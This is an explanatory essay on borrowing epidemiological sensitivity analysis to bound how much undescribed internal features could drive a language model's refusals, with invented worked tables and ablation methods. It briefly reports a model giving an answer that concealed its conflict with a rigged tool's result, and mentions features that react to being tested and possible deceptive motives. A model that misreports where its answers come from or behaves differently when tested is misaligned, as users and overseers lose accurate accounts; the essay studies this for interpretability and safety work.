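# Bounding how much unnamed internal features could drive a model's safety-relevant decisions

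## Confounders, internal features and the part of a model left unnamed

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a trained model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Its tools find patterns in the model's internal activity and name some of them ("harmful request", "French text"), leaving the rest unnamed. A safety claim may rest on the named patterns, for example the claim that a model refuses dangerous requests because it detects the danger. Anyone who makes such a claim has to say how much of the behaviour the unnamed patterns could account for.

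Epidemiologists have faced a similar problem since the 1950s, when statisticians argued over whether some hidden trait, rather than cigarettes, could explain lung cancer among smokers. They calculate how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to overturn a finding. Their formulas are not specific to disease, but no published study appears to have applied them to undescribed features inside a model.

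### Confounding

A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes one look like a cause of the other. For example, smoking can make coffee look like a cause of heart disease, because heavy coffee drinkers smoke more than light ones and smoking damages the heart. In the invented figures below, 10% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers fall ill however much coffee they drink, so coffee has no effect.

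| | Heavy coffee drinkers | Light coffee drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 60 ill of 600 (10%) | 20 ill of 200 (10%) |
| Non-smokers | 8 ill of 400 (2%) | 16 ill of 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 68 ill of 1,000 (6.8%) | 36 ill of 1,000 (3.6%) |

A reader who sees only the bottom row gets a risk ratio (the probability of illness in one group divided by the probability in the other) of 68/36, or 1.89, and may conclude that coffee nearly doubles the risk. Standardization, one way to adjust for smoking, corrects this mistake by calculating the risk each group would have if both contained the same share of smokers. In the whole sample 800 of 2,000 people smoke, so the standardized risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2% for both heavy and light coffee drinkers, which gives a ratio of 1.

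Adjustment changes findings in real data too, and can even reverse them. Kenah (2024), in *Rothman diagrams*, reanalyzes a study of 1,314 women in Newcastle in which 24% of the smokers died within 20 years, against 31% of the non-smokers. Smoking looks protective if age is ignored, because the older women smoked less and were more likely to die. Standardized to the age distribution of the whole sample, the risks of death are 30.6% for smokers and 25.6% for non-smokers.

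Lukic, Barnung and colleagues (2020), in *Coffee consumption and overall and cause-specific mortality*, followed 117,228 Norwegian women. Of those who drank more than six cups a day, 58% smoked, compared with 24% of those who drank one cup or less. After adjustment for age alone, the heaviest drinkers had a hazard ratio for cardiovascular death (roughly, the ratio of the two groups' death rates at any moment) of 1.32. After further adjustment for smoking, weight, alcohol, exercise and education, it was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.02. Among women who had never smoked, it was 0.32. That last figure is based on few deaths, but the gap between 0.85 and 0.32 suggests that adjusting for a confounder recorded in broad categories may remove only part of its influence.

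Now suppose nobody in the invented study had asked about smoking. Only the bottom row of the table survives. An analyst might guess from other surveys that 60% of heavy drinkers and 20% of light drinkers smoke, and would still have to guess how dangerous smoking is:

| Assumed effect of smoking on the risk | Risk ratio left over for coffee |
|---|---|
| None | 1.89 |
| Doubles it | 1.42 |
| Multiplies it by 5 | 1.00 |
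| Multiplies it by 10 | 0.83 |

All four lines fit the observed 68 and 36 cases exactly. Choosing between them would take knowledge from outside the study, not more patients. An unmeasured confounder therefore leaves a range of possible answers instead of one.

VanderWeele and Ding (2017) point out in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* that no one can be sure the list of measured confounders is complete. Their example is a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely as breast-fed ones to die of respiratory infection. The investigators had adjusted for age, birth weight, social status, the mother's education and family income, but not for smoking, which is plausibly associated with both less breastfeeding and more respiratory deaths. Sensitivity analysis means working out how the conclusion changes with the assumed strength of an unmeasured cause.

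### How a language model computes

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In between, it computes with activation vectors, which are lists of numbers, one for each token position. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models whose activation vectors each have fewer than 5,000 entries.

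Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set out the standard design, the transformer. The model first looks up a starting vector for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, and the MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each position on its own. Both blocks add their output to the vector that was already there. If r₀ is the starting vector, the vector after layer i is

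rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the attention output and mᵢ the MLP output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A later layer can cancel something in the stream only by adding its opposite, so early contributions stay available to everything downstream.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The gap between two logits therefore determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the token that starts a refusal scores 2.2 above the token that starts a compliant answer, the refusal token is about nine times as likely, since e^2.2 is about 9. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

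A site is one layer and one token position where somebody records or changes the model's activity. Anyone with access to the model can read every number at a site, overwrite some of them and rerun the rest of the computation, which epidemiologists cannot do with patients.

### Splitting an activation into named and unnamed parts

A feature is a pattern in the internal activity that researchers treat as one unit, such as a direction in the space of activation vectors or a single neuron. A named feature has a description that people can read and that someone has checked against the model's behaviour. With these terms, any activation vector h splits into three pieces:

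h = named part + undescribed features + reconstruction error

The unnamed part of a model consists of undescribed features and reconstruction error. Undescribed features are units the tool found but nobody has described and checked. Reconstruction error is whatever the tool's units fail to rebuild.

Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Let h = (4.2, 4.4, 2.5), and suppose a tool rebuilds it from two features. The first, named "harmful request", has direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and strength 5, so it contributes (4, 3, 0). The second has no description. It has direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and strength 2.5, so it contributes (0, 1.5, 2). The rebuilt vector is (4, 4.5, 2), which leaves a reconstruction error of (0.2, −0.1, 0.5). The unnamed part is the second contribution plus the error, which is (0.2, 1.4, 2.5).

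The squared length of h, the usual measure of its size, is 43.25, and that of the error is 0.30, less than 1% of the total. This small error means the reconstruction is accurate, but it doesn't show how many of the units have descriptions. The unnamed part has a squared length of 8.25, which is 19% of the total. The 19% is not an exact share, because the named and unnamed parts point partly in the same direction, so their squared lengths (25 and 8.25) add up to less than 43.25.

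The size of the unnamed part is also a poor guide to its influence, which depends on what the rest of the model does with it. Suppose a later layer responds only to the third number of the vector. It receives 2.5, all from the unnamed part, and the feature "harmful request" has no effect on it. A layer that responds only to the first number receives 4.2, of which 4 comes from the named feature.

### Three ways of naming, and what each leaves over

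A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few entries from a dictionary that has many more entries than the vector has numbers. For each input, it computes a strength for every entry and sets most of the strengths to zero. It then multiplies the remaining strengths by their entries' directions and adds up the results, together with a constant that is the same for every input (zero in the example above). Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector while keeping the number of active entries low. People or other models then describe an entry from the passages on which it is most active.

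Subtracting the dictionary's reconstruction from the original activation leaves the error vector, x − Sae(x). Engels and colleagues call the variance that such dictionaries leave unexplained their "dark matter". A linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector, so the error is not just noise. This suggests that the dictionary misses whole groups of directions. Larger dictionaries also do badly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones, so using a larger one may not eliminate the error.

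Neurons, the hidden units inside an MLP block, need no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* how each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. The contributions of all the neurons in a block sum to the block's output, so that output has no error vector. The neurons' contributions do not account for the whole residual stream, which also contains the attention outputs and the starting vector.

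Neurons have been hard to describe. In one image model, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and such findings pushed much of the field towards dictionaries. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata recalls that a 2023 project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, a recent model, the essay counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% have one main function and only 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and notes that the results depend on where the thresholds are set, especially for weak activations.

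In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested how much of a neuron's behavior its description captures. A judge model given only the description could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicting the strength of the firing token by token was harder. When simulated strong activations replaced the real ones, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The remaining 27% counts as unnamed even though the neuron has a description.

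The same paper reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, raises its prediction loss by 2.9%. That would leave a short list of neurons to describe for any one token. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that the list gets longer with scale. The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest one, but about twenty times as many per token.

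A description can also cover when a neuron activates but omit what it does to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" in two unrelated settings, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description covers when the neuron activates and does not mention "John". Because descriptions can have this gap, the definition of a named feature includes a check against behaviour.

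The newest of the three methods produces ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first writes a text about an activation vector, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training rewards texts that help the second copy rebuild the vector accurately. The leftover is the original vector minus the rebuilt one. The texts account for 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Because the first copy samples its words at random, a second run on the same vector gives a different text and leftover.

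Reconstruction error is one of two gaps here, and the other is that the texts contain false statements. One text cited a particular Korean chronicle for a passage that concerned Korean historical records but did not include that source. Deleting true statements from a text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this too noisy to verify single statements. A rebuilt vector may therefore depend partly on false statements, and that part does not count as named.

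### Why safety decisions raise the question

A model's answer is rarely enough to establish why the model gave it. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which gave the user a false picture of where the number came from. Text explanations and a separate tracing method both pointed to an answer the model had computed before it called the tool, which a reader could only have guessed from the transcript.

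The same is true when a model decides whether to refuse a request or comply with it, or whether to report a problem to its user or conceal it. Each decision may depend on an internal feature that nobody has described, and a different input could switch that feature off. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that people who do not understand a model's internal mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. The same opacity also makes it hard to find definitive evidence that the danger is real.

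In an invented test of 2,000 requests, the named feature "harmful request" is active on 1,000, and the model refuses 900 of those. It refuses 150 of the other 1,000, so the risk ratio is 6. The named feature may cause the refusals, but the phrasing of the requests could also explain some or all of the ratio. Suppose most of the harmful requests share a stilted phrasing typical of safety tests. This phrasing helps activate the named feature, and it also activates an undescribed feature that pushes the model towards refusal. Phrasing is then a confounder, as smoking was in the coffee table, and the model might comply with the same requests in everyday wording.

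Unlike smoking in a study whose questionnaire left it out, the unnamed part of an activation is fully recorded, though undescribed. Subtracting the named part from the activation h leaves a vector that researchers can delete, or replace with the corresponding vector from another input, to see whether the model's refusals change. Such experiments can narrow the range of possible effects on the inputs tested, but they cannot measure the effect of a feature that is inactive on all of them. The remaining questions are how far the unnamed part could move a model's safety-relevant decisions, which assumptions that limit depends on, and whether it can ever be tight enough to rule out a hidden shortcut or a deceptive motive.

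## Stating the claim to be bounded and the assumptions it needs

Nobody can put a number on the claim that a model refuses dangerous requests because it detects the danger. The sentence leaves open what counts as a refusal, where in the model the detection takes place, which requests it covers and what the model would do otherwise. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend that researchers first state an estimand, which is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. For the invented test of 2,000 requests, the estimand has four components:

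- The decision is whether the reply refuses the request, under a written rule for judging replies. The testers switch off the random choice of tokens, so the same request always gets the same reply.
- The site is the residual stream after layer 20, at the last token of the request.
- The inputs are 2,000 requests that the testers drew from a larger pool: 1,000 on which the named feature "harmful request" is active, meaning that its strength is above zero, and 1,000 on which it is not.
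- The comparison is between two states of the model's activity, such as the named feature active against inactive, or the unnamed part intact against replaced.

A claim about the unnamed part also has to specify the tool and the list of descriptions, because these determine what is left over. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 subsets of the network that each compute the function perfectly. They also tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect ways to locate one or the other in the same network. Two teams could therefore each validate a named part and still disagree about what is unnamed, so a bound holds only for one stated decomposition.

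### Three claims about the unnamed part

The refusal rate in the test is 75 percentage points higher when the named feature is active than when it is not. The association claim is that the named feature, and not something unnamed, accounts for this gap. In the invented figures below, the claim is false:

| | "Harmful request" active | "Harmful request" not active |
|---|---|---|
| Undescribed feature active | 897 refusals of 920 (97.5%) | 117 refusals of 120 (97.5%) |
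| Undescribed feature not active | 3 refusals of 80 (3.75%) | 33 refusals of 880 (3.75%) |
| All requests | 900 refusals of 1,000 (90%) | 150 refusals of 1,000 (15%) |

The named feature makes no difference within either of the upper rows, yet the bottom row matches the test exactly. The undescribed feature has to be very strong to produce this match. It is active on 92% of one group and 12% of the other, and refusals are 26 times as common when it is active as when it is not.

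Real models contain features that predict a behaviour without driving it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe, a simple classifier that reads truth or falsehood off the activations of the model Gemma-2-9B. They ranked a sparse autoencoder's features by how closely each one's direction matches the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to each. Only about 12% of the top features on one list were also on the other. Deleting features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number deleted. Deleting features from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. Part of the difference may be due to the probe's ranking ignoring how active each feature is. Deleting features from a selection that took activity into account flipped 17.6%.

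The tested-input claim bounds how much the refusals on these 2,000 requests change when researchers replace the unnamed part with the unnamed part from another request. Researchers can do this without understanding what they replace, and they pick the replacement at random, so no common cause can link it to the refusals. The model can process the same request twice, once with the unnamed part intact and once with it replaced. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, explains why medical researchers can't make the same comparison, using invented hospitals that do or do not run a prenatal program. Nobody can observe what mortality in the same hospital would have been without the program, so researchers compare different hospitals and have to assume that the two groups are alike.

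The untested-input claim is that changing the unnamed part would not move the decision by more than a stated amount on any request a user might send. An experiment on 2,000 requests cannot establish this, because it misses any feature that is inactive on all of them. The claim therefore needs either an assumption, such as that future requests resemble the tested ones, or a mathematical proof that covers every activation vector in some region.

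Only the association claim is open to confounding in the strict sense, where a common cause creates a link that looks like an effect. If the tested-input claim is wrong, it is because the replacement was badly specified or the sample was too small. The untested-input claim fails when results from the tested inputs don't hold for new ones. Joshi and colleagues make similar distinctions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which consists of association, intervention and counterfactual. If activations predict refusal, researchers may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If editing the activations changes refusal, researchers may claim that effect for the conditions they tested, but not for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

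### The roles an unnamed feature can have

Write N for the named feature, U for an unnamed one and R for refusal, with an arrow wherever one thing influences another. U can have four roles:

- Common cause: N ← U → R
- Mediator: N → U → R
- Independent cause: N → R ← U, where the two effects add up
- Partner in an interaction: N → R ← U, where the effect of N depends on U

An analyst who defends the association claim should adjust for a common cause but not for a mediator, because adjusting for a mediator removes part of N's real effect. The analyst doesn't need to adjust for an independent cause, because it does not create a false effect of N. But an independent cause may switch refusals off while N stays active, so it can still matter for safety and may decide whether the other two claims hold.

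The model's order of computation rules out some of these roles. Layers run in sequence, and attention in a standard language model carries information only from earlier token positions to later ones. In a single pass, a feature in a layer after N can be a mediator but not a common cause, while a feature in a layer before N can be a common cause but not a mediator. Epidemiologists often have to argue about which of two things came first, but here the architecture fixes the order. This changes once the model writes a reply, because each token it produces becomes input, so a late layer at one step can affect an early layer at the next. The running example therefore places its site at the last token of the request.

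Two features at the same site cannot cause each other. If they tend to be active together, something earlier produced both, such as the stilted phrasing of safety tests. (Their measured strengths may also be linked because the tool computes both from one vector.) Adjusting for U removes the confounding to the extent that the phrasing affects refusals through U. Some of the phrasing's influence may bypass the site, since attention lets later layers use information from other token positions. The unnamed part at one site therefore does not include all of the unnamed activity in the model.

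The order does not determine how strong an arrow is or whether two features interact. In a separate invented case, a model refuses 80% of harmful requests when the named and unnamed parts of its activity are both intact, and 10% when researchers replace both with activity from harmless requests. It refuses 25% with only the named part intact and 20% with only the unnamed part intact. Replacing the unnamed part in the intact model lowers the refusal rate by 55 points (80 to 25), but restoring it alone after both are replaced raises the rate by only 10 (10 to 20). This 45-point difference is the interaction. Replacing only the named part lowers the rate by 60 points, so the two separate drops add up to 115 points, although replacing both parts lowers it by only 70. The share of refusals due to the unnamed part therefore has no single value in this case.

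Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the usual form of activation patching contains this interaction. Patching means replacing one component's activity with its activity on another input. They ranked attention heads (the units that make up an attention block) by the loss from replacing each one, and again by the gain from restoring it. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 when the inputs differed by a single word, but 0.15 on another task, in which GPT-2 medium has to complete a sentence with the right name. A claim about the unnamed part should therefore include which run is the baseline and how different the replacement input is.

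Researchers can also miss interactions when they change one site at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove this for idealised connections between sites and propose changing two sites together. When they tried this on a known pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. This result, which they call exploratory, suggests that some interactions are small, but researchers have to check each case.

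### Assumptions in epidemiology and in models

Epidemiologists who adjust for confounders assume that none is missing from their list. *Causal Inference: A Tale of Three Frameworks* (2025) gives the formal version:

A ⊥ Y(a) | L

One assumption is that, among units with the same measured confounders L, the exposure A is unrelated to Y(a), the outcome each unit would have at exposure level a. Sensitivity analysis relaxes this assumption but usually keeps the others. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) points out that nobody can test those others directly with observed data. Access to a model's internals makes some of them easier to satisfy.

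Consistency means that a unit observed at some exposure has the outcome it would have had if somebody had set that exposure. It fails in Labrecque's example if hospitals run the prenatal program differently from the protocol. Researchers can set an activation vector exactly, but they can remove its unnamed part by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another request, and each method may give a different refusal rate. The edited vector may also be one that no text would produce. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists, among the assumptions behind patching, that the edit does not activate dormant parallel circuits. If the edit does activate them, the experiment measures an effect that the intact model never shows.

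Overlap, also called positivity, requires exposed and unexposed units at every level of the confounders. If only specialised hospitals used the prenatal program, a regression would still produce a single estimate of its effect, but that estimate would apply only to specialised hospitals. In the table of refusals, the 80 and the 120 requests provide the overlap, and without them adjustment could not separate the two features.

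A fuller description of the confounders captures more of the confounding but makes overlap harder to achieve, because it leaves fewer comparable cases. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) describes this tradeoff for texts. Adjusting for the entire activation vector would make overlap impossible. The tool computes the named feature's strength from that vector, so any two requests with the same vector would also have the same feature strength. Researchers can create missing combinations by editing activations, but not for a rare trigger that nobody has thought of.

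The no-interference assumption means one unit's exposure does not affect another unit's outcome. Vaccination violates this assumption because vaccinating one person also protects their neighbours. Requests in separate conversations satisfy it by design, unless the model keeps a memory between conversations or several copies of it work together. Token positions within a request influence each other, so the unit of analysis should be the whole request.

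A finding also has to be stable to be useful elsewhere. A measurement on one pool of requests may not carry over to other languages, longer conversations or the next version of the model. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes testing this directly. He checked a prediction about small recurrent networks on 300 new networks, then froze all settings and tested conditions outside the original range, where the claim held in all 160 cases. Such a test supports the claim for the new conditions but does not prove it for all others.

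Epidemiologists can also usually assume that studying a confounder, such as a gene, does not change it. A model, however, may contain features that respond to signs that it is being tested.

### Wrong labels as a mismeasured confounder

The last standard assumption is correct measurement. In Labrecque's example, the program lowers neonatal mortality by 0.3 per 1,000 births. If the records misclassify 10 of the 50 hospitals in each group, the apparent reduction shrinks to 0.18. When a confounder is measured with error, adjusting for it leaves some of the bias, as may have happened with the broad smoking categories in the Norwegian coffee study.

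A computer records activations exactly, so measurement error in a model comes mainly from the descriptions. Suppose that researchers describe the undescribed feature in the table of refusals as "test phrasing". Instead of using its recorded strength, they ask a second model to mark the requests that fit the description. The marks are wrong on a random 10% of requests. Adjusting for them gives these invented refusal rates:

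| | "Harmful request" active | "Harmful request" not active |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as test phrasing | 96.6% of 836 | 55.4% of 196 |
| Not marked | 56.3% of 164 | 5.1% of 804 |
| Standardized to the whole sample | 77.1% | 31.1% |

The standardized ratio is 2.5, although the named feature has no effect and correct marks would give a ratio of 1. Each row still mixes requests with and without the undescribed feature, in proportions that differ between the columns. Among the requests marked as test phrasing, that feature is active on 99% of those in the left column and 55% of those in the right. If the marks were wrong on 5% of requests, the ratio would still be 1.8. That is about the error rate of the judge model that Tigges and colleagues used to tell a neuron's passages from random text. These calculations assume that the errors are unrelated to the named feature and to the refusals. Errors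 related to either could raise or lower the ratio.

Researchers can avoid this error by adjusting for the feature's recorded strength, but some bias may remain because the feature may be an imperfect stand-in for the phrasing. The named feature's label also matters. If the feature labeled "harmful request" in fact responds to test phrasing, the association may be real but its interpretation wrong. The LessWrong forum post *your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* argues that reproducing how researchers assigned their labels will matter more than reproducing their code. This seems right for a bound on the unnamed part, since every wrong label adds activity to the named part that doesn't belong there.

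### How often interpretability papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu audited how interpretability papers handle the assumptions behind their causal claims. One coder examined ten papers, chosen to cover four kinds of method. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a performance score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify this, and three more did so in part.

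Two coders then classified 30 papers independently. They again found no dedicated section, and counted between 19 and 26 papers that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.56 for the type of causal claim, 0.52 for whether the paper tested its claim, 0.43 for substituting a score for an assumption, and only 0.26 for the disclosure of assumptions.

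These coders read titles, abstracts and basic metadata, where a section on assumptions would not normally appear, so their zero out of 30 adds little to the zero out of ten. Neither sample was random, so the audit does not estimate how common the problem is, but it does better at supporting the remedy. Lin and Liu ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions by number, test or stress the core ones, and explain how the conclusion changes if they fail. A sensitivity bound quantifies how much the conclusion could change.

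Joshi and colleagues used language models to annotate 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the wording of each claim with the evidence for it. Of the claims with valid scores, 53.5% used language from a higher rung of the causal ladder than the method supports. Typically, an experiment shows that editing some components changes the output, and the paper then calls those components "the circuit" for a behaviour. The share falls to 47% if conventional phrases of this kind do not count. Joshi and colleagues stress that the figure concerns wording, not whether the findings are correct. A safety case would have the same mismatch if it reported a result on tested inputs and concluded that no unnamed feature can override a refusal.

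### The nearest published bounds

Three standard tools of sensitivity analysis appear to have no published application to a model's internals. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio an unmeasured confounder must have with both the cause and the outcome to fully account for the association between them. Rosenbaum bounds limit how much a hidden trait can change the odds of exposure between two otherwise similar units. Omitted-variable bounds limit the error from leaving a variable out of an analysis.

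Related work uses sparse autoencoders and bounds on missing variables for other purposes. Zhong and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent whole texts) and use its features as measured confounders in studies of how, for example, media coverage affects votes on a bill. They assume that the features capture all the confounding, and do not bound what the features miss. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, bound how much missing variables could change a variable's importance for predicting an outcome from a dataset.

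The closest existing work is *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024). It estimates how one attribute of a text, such as humour, affects readers when the rest of the text stays comparable. No one can represent the rest completely, so the method adapts an omitted-variable bound to cover the error from what the representation leaves out. The bound's width depends partly on how strong an influence the analyst has to assume for the omitted information. To apply the method to a model, a researcher would replace the attribute with the named feature, the rest of the text with the unnamed part, and the reader's response with the model's refusal. In studies of readers, randomly assigning texts protects against confounders outside the text. Without random sampling of tokens, a model's reply depends only on its input and its fixed weights, so any confounder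 of the refusals must act through one or the other.

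## Measuring how much the unnamed part changes a decision

To measure how much a decision depends on the unnamed part, researchers take it out, run the rest of the model and see whether the reply changes. The general name for this is ablation. In resampling, which is one form of ablation, the same part from another input fills the gap. For the invented test of 2,000 requests, one measurement takes five steps:

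1. Run the model on a request and record the activation vector h at the chosen site, the residual stream after layer 20 at the request's last token.
2. Add up the contributions of the named features and subtract the sum from h. What remains is the unnamed part, u.
3. Choose a replacement u′ and write h − u + u′ back at the site.
4. Run the later layers and let the model write its reply.
5. Judge the reply by the same written rule as before and compare the two decisions.

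Suppose the testers do this ten times for each request, each time taking u′ from a donor, another request chosen at random from the test. Of the 20,000 reruns, 800 end in a different decision: 500 change from refusal to compliance and 300 from compliance to refusal. The testers switched off random token sampling, so each request's refusal probability was either 0 or 1 before the replacement. After it, the probability is the share of the request's reruns that end in refusal. Resampling therefore moves the refusal probability by 800/20,000 = 0.04 on average.

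The overall refusal rate moves much less, from 52.5% to 51.5%, because most of the flips cancel out. A tester who compared only the two rates would understate the effect by a factor of four. The average of 0.04 also leaves open how the flips are distributed. They may come from 800 requests that flip with one donor in ten, or from 80 requests that flip with every donor, in which case the reply to those 80 depends entirely on the unnamed part. (The figure has sampling error too, since other requests and donors would give a slightly different one.)

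### Choosing a replacement

The replacement can be zero, the average unnamed part over many requests, or the unnamed part of one donor. In the earlier example, the vector is h = (4.2, 4.4, 2.5) and its named part is (4, 3, 0). Suppose a later layer supports refusal only when the third number in h is above 1, and this number is between 2 and 3 on nearly every request.

| Unnamed part | Vector at the site | Decision |
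|---|---|---|
| Original: (0.2, 1.4, 2.5) | (4.2, 4.4, 2.5) | Refuses |
| Zero: (0, 0, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | Complies |
| Average: (0.1, 1.0, 2.4) | (4.1, 4.0, 2.4) | Refuses |
| From a donor: (−0.3, 0.8, 2.2) | (3.7, 3.8, 2.2) | Refuses |

Zeroing flips the decision, but the third number is much the same for every request, so it can't be why the model refuses some requests and not others. The LessWrong post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes the same problem for circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task. If part of a model is constant but not zero, zeroing it can give a good circuit a very bad score, while resampling it leaves the score very good.

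Setting the unnamed part to zero needs no other inputs and gives the same result every time. It also tests whether the named part can sustain the decision alone. Replacing the unnamed part with its average keeps what is constant across requests and removes what varies, and it still takes only one run per request. However, it can create a state that no request produces. For example, a feature with strength 10 on half the requests and 0 on the rest has an average of 5, and later layers may respond to 5 differently than to either 10 or 0.

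Resampling uses values that the model actually computes, and it matches the tested-input claim, which is about swapping unnamed parts between requests. It takes more runs, and the result depends on the donors, the requests that supply the swapped-in values. With a random donor, the test may combine the named part of a request for a weapon with the unnamed part of a request for a recipe. A donor on the same topic makes a more natural combination, but it brings back much of the same unnamed content, so the test may miss that content's effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise called interchange ablation, in which the donor is the same text, minimally changed so that it has a different correct answer. For refusals, this could be a dangerous request with one word changed to make it harmless. Random donors seem the best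 choice for the main figure, with zeroing and minimal edits as checks.

### Keeping only the unnamed part

The reverse test replaces the named part with that of a harmless request and leaves the unnamed part alone. If the model still refuses, the unnamed part is enough to produce the refusal. This can happen even when removing the unnamed part changes nothing, as the table shows for a dangerous request on which both parts support refusal:

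| The model refuses if | Only the unnamed part replaced | Only the unnamed part kept |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts support it (AND) | Complies | Complies |
| Either part supports it (OR) | Refuses | Refuses |

Used alone, the removal test would make the unnamed part look irrelevant in the OR case, and the reverse test would do the same in the AND case. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for connections between a model's components. Overwriting parts of a normal run finds every input to an AND gate but not every input to an OR gate, and restoring parts in a corrupted run does the opposite. Both methods find components whose effects add up. Most circuit-finding methods only overwrite. Chen and colleagues also found that OR gates in language models typically connect backup paths for the same function, so a removal test is likely to miss an unnamed backup.

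The two tests can also measure effects of different sizes. In the earlier invented example, removing the unnamed part lowered the refusal rate by 55 points, while restoring only that part raised it by 10.

### How much dictionaries leave out

Most published figures cover only reconstruction error. Researchers replace the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, which removes the error but keeps the undescribed features. The figures therefore leave out a large share of the unnamed part.

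Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one autoencoder for each of four models with about a billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. They used activations from the residual stream about 85% of the way through the layers. The autoencoders explain 83% of the variance in these activations on average (81% to 87% depending on the model), leaving about 17% as error. An automated procedure then described the features and scored how clearly each description identifies its feature. Only 4% to 10% of the descriptions passed a strict threshold, depending on the model. Most features in these dictionaries would therefore currently count as unnamed, though better descriptions might raise the share that pass, and that share doesn't measure how much of the activity those features account for.

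When Ognev and colleagues put the rebuilt vectors back into the models, the dictionaries recovered 96% of the loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text: it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The recovered share is

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_rebuilt) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

where L_ablated is the loss after replacing the entire activation with zero or with its average. That baseline makes the score flattering. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, the rebuilt vectors raise it to 2.2, and zeroing the whole residual stream raises it to 12, which is about what uniform guessing among 160,000 tokens would give. The loss recovered is 9.8/10, or 98%. With a baseline of 7 it would be 96%. Almost any reconstruction does well against a model that can no longer predict text.

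Another measure is the training compute that would produce an intact model with the same loss as the damaged one. Larger training runs reduce loss slowly, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large cut in compute. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute, a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 leaves the equivalent of (2.0/2.2)^20, or 15%, of the original training compute. OpenAI reported in 2024 that when GPT-4 ran on the output of a dictionary with 16 million entries, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The conversion needs a scaling curve for the model, and the result is sensitive to that curve. With an exponent of −0.1 instead of −0.05, the 15% becomes 39%.

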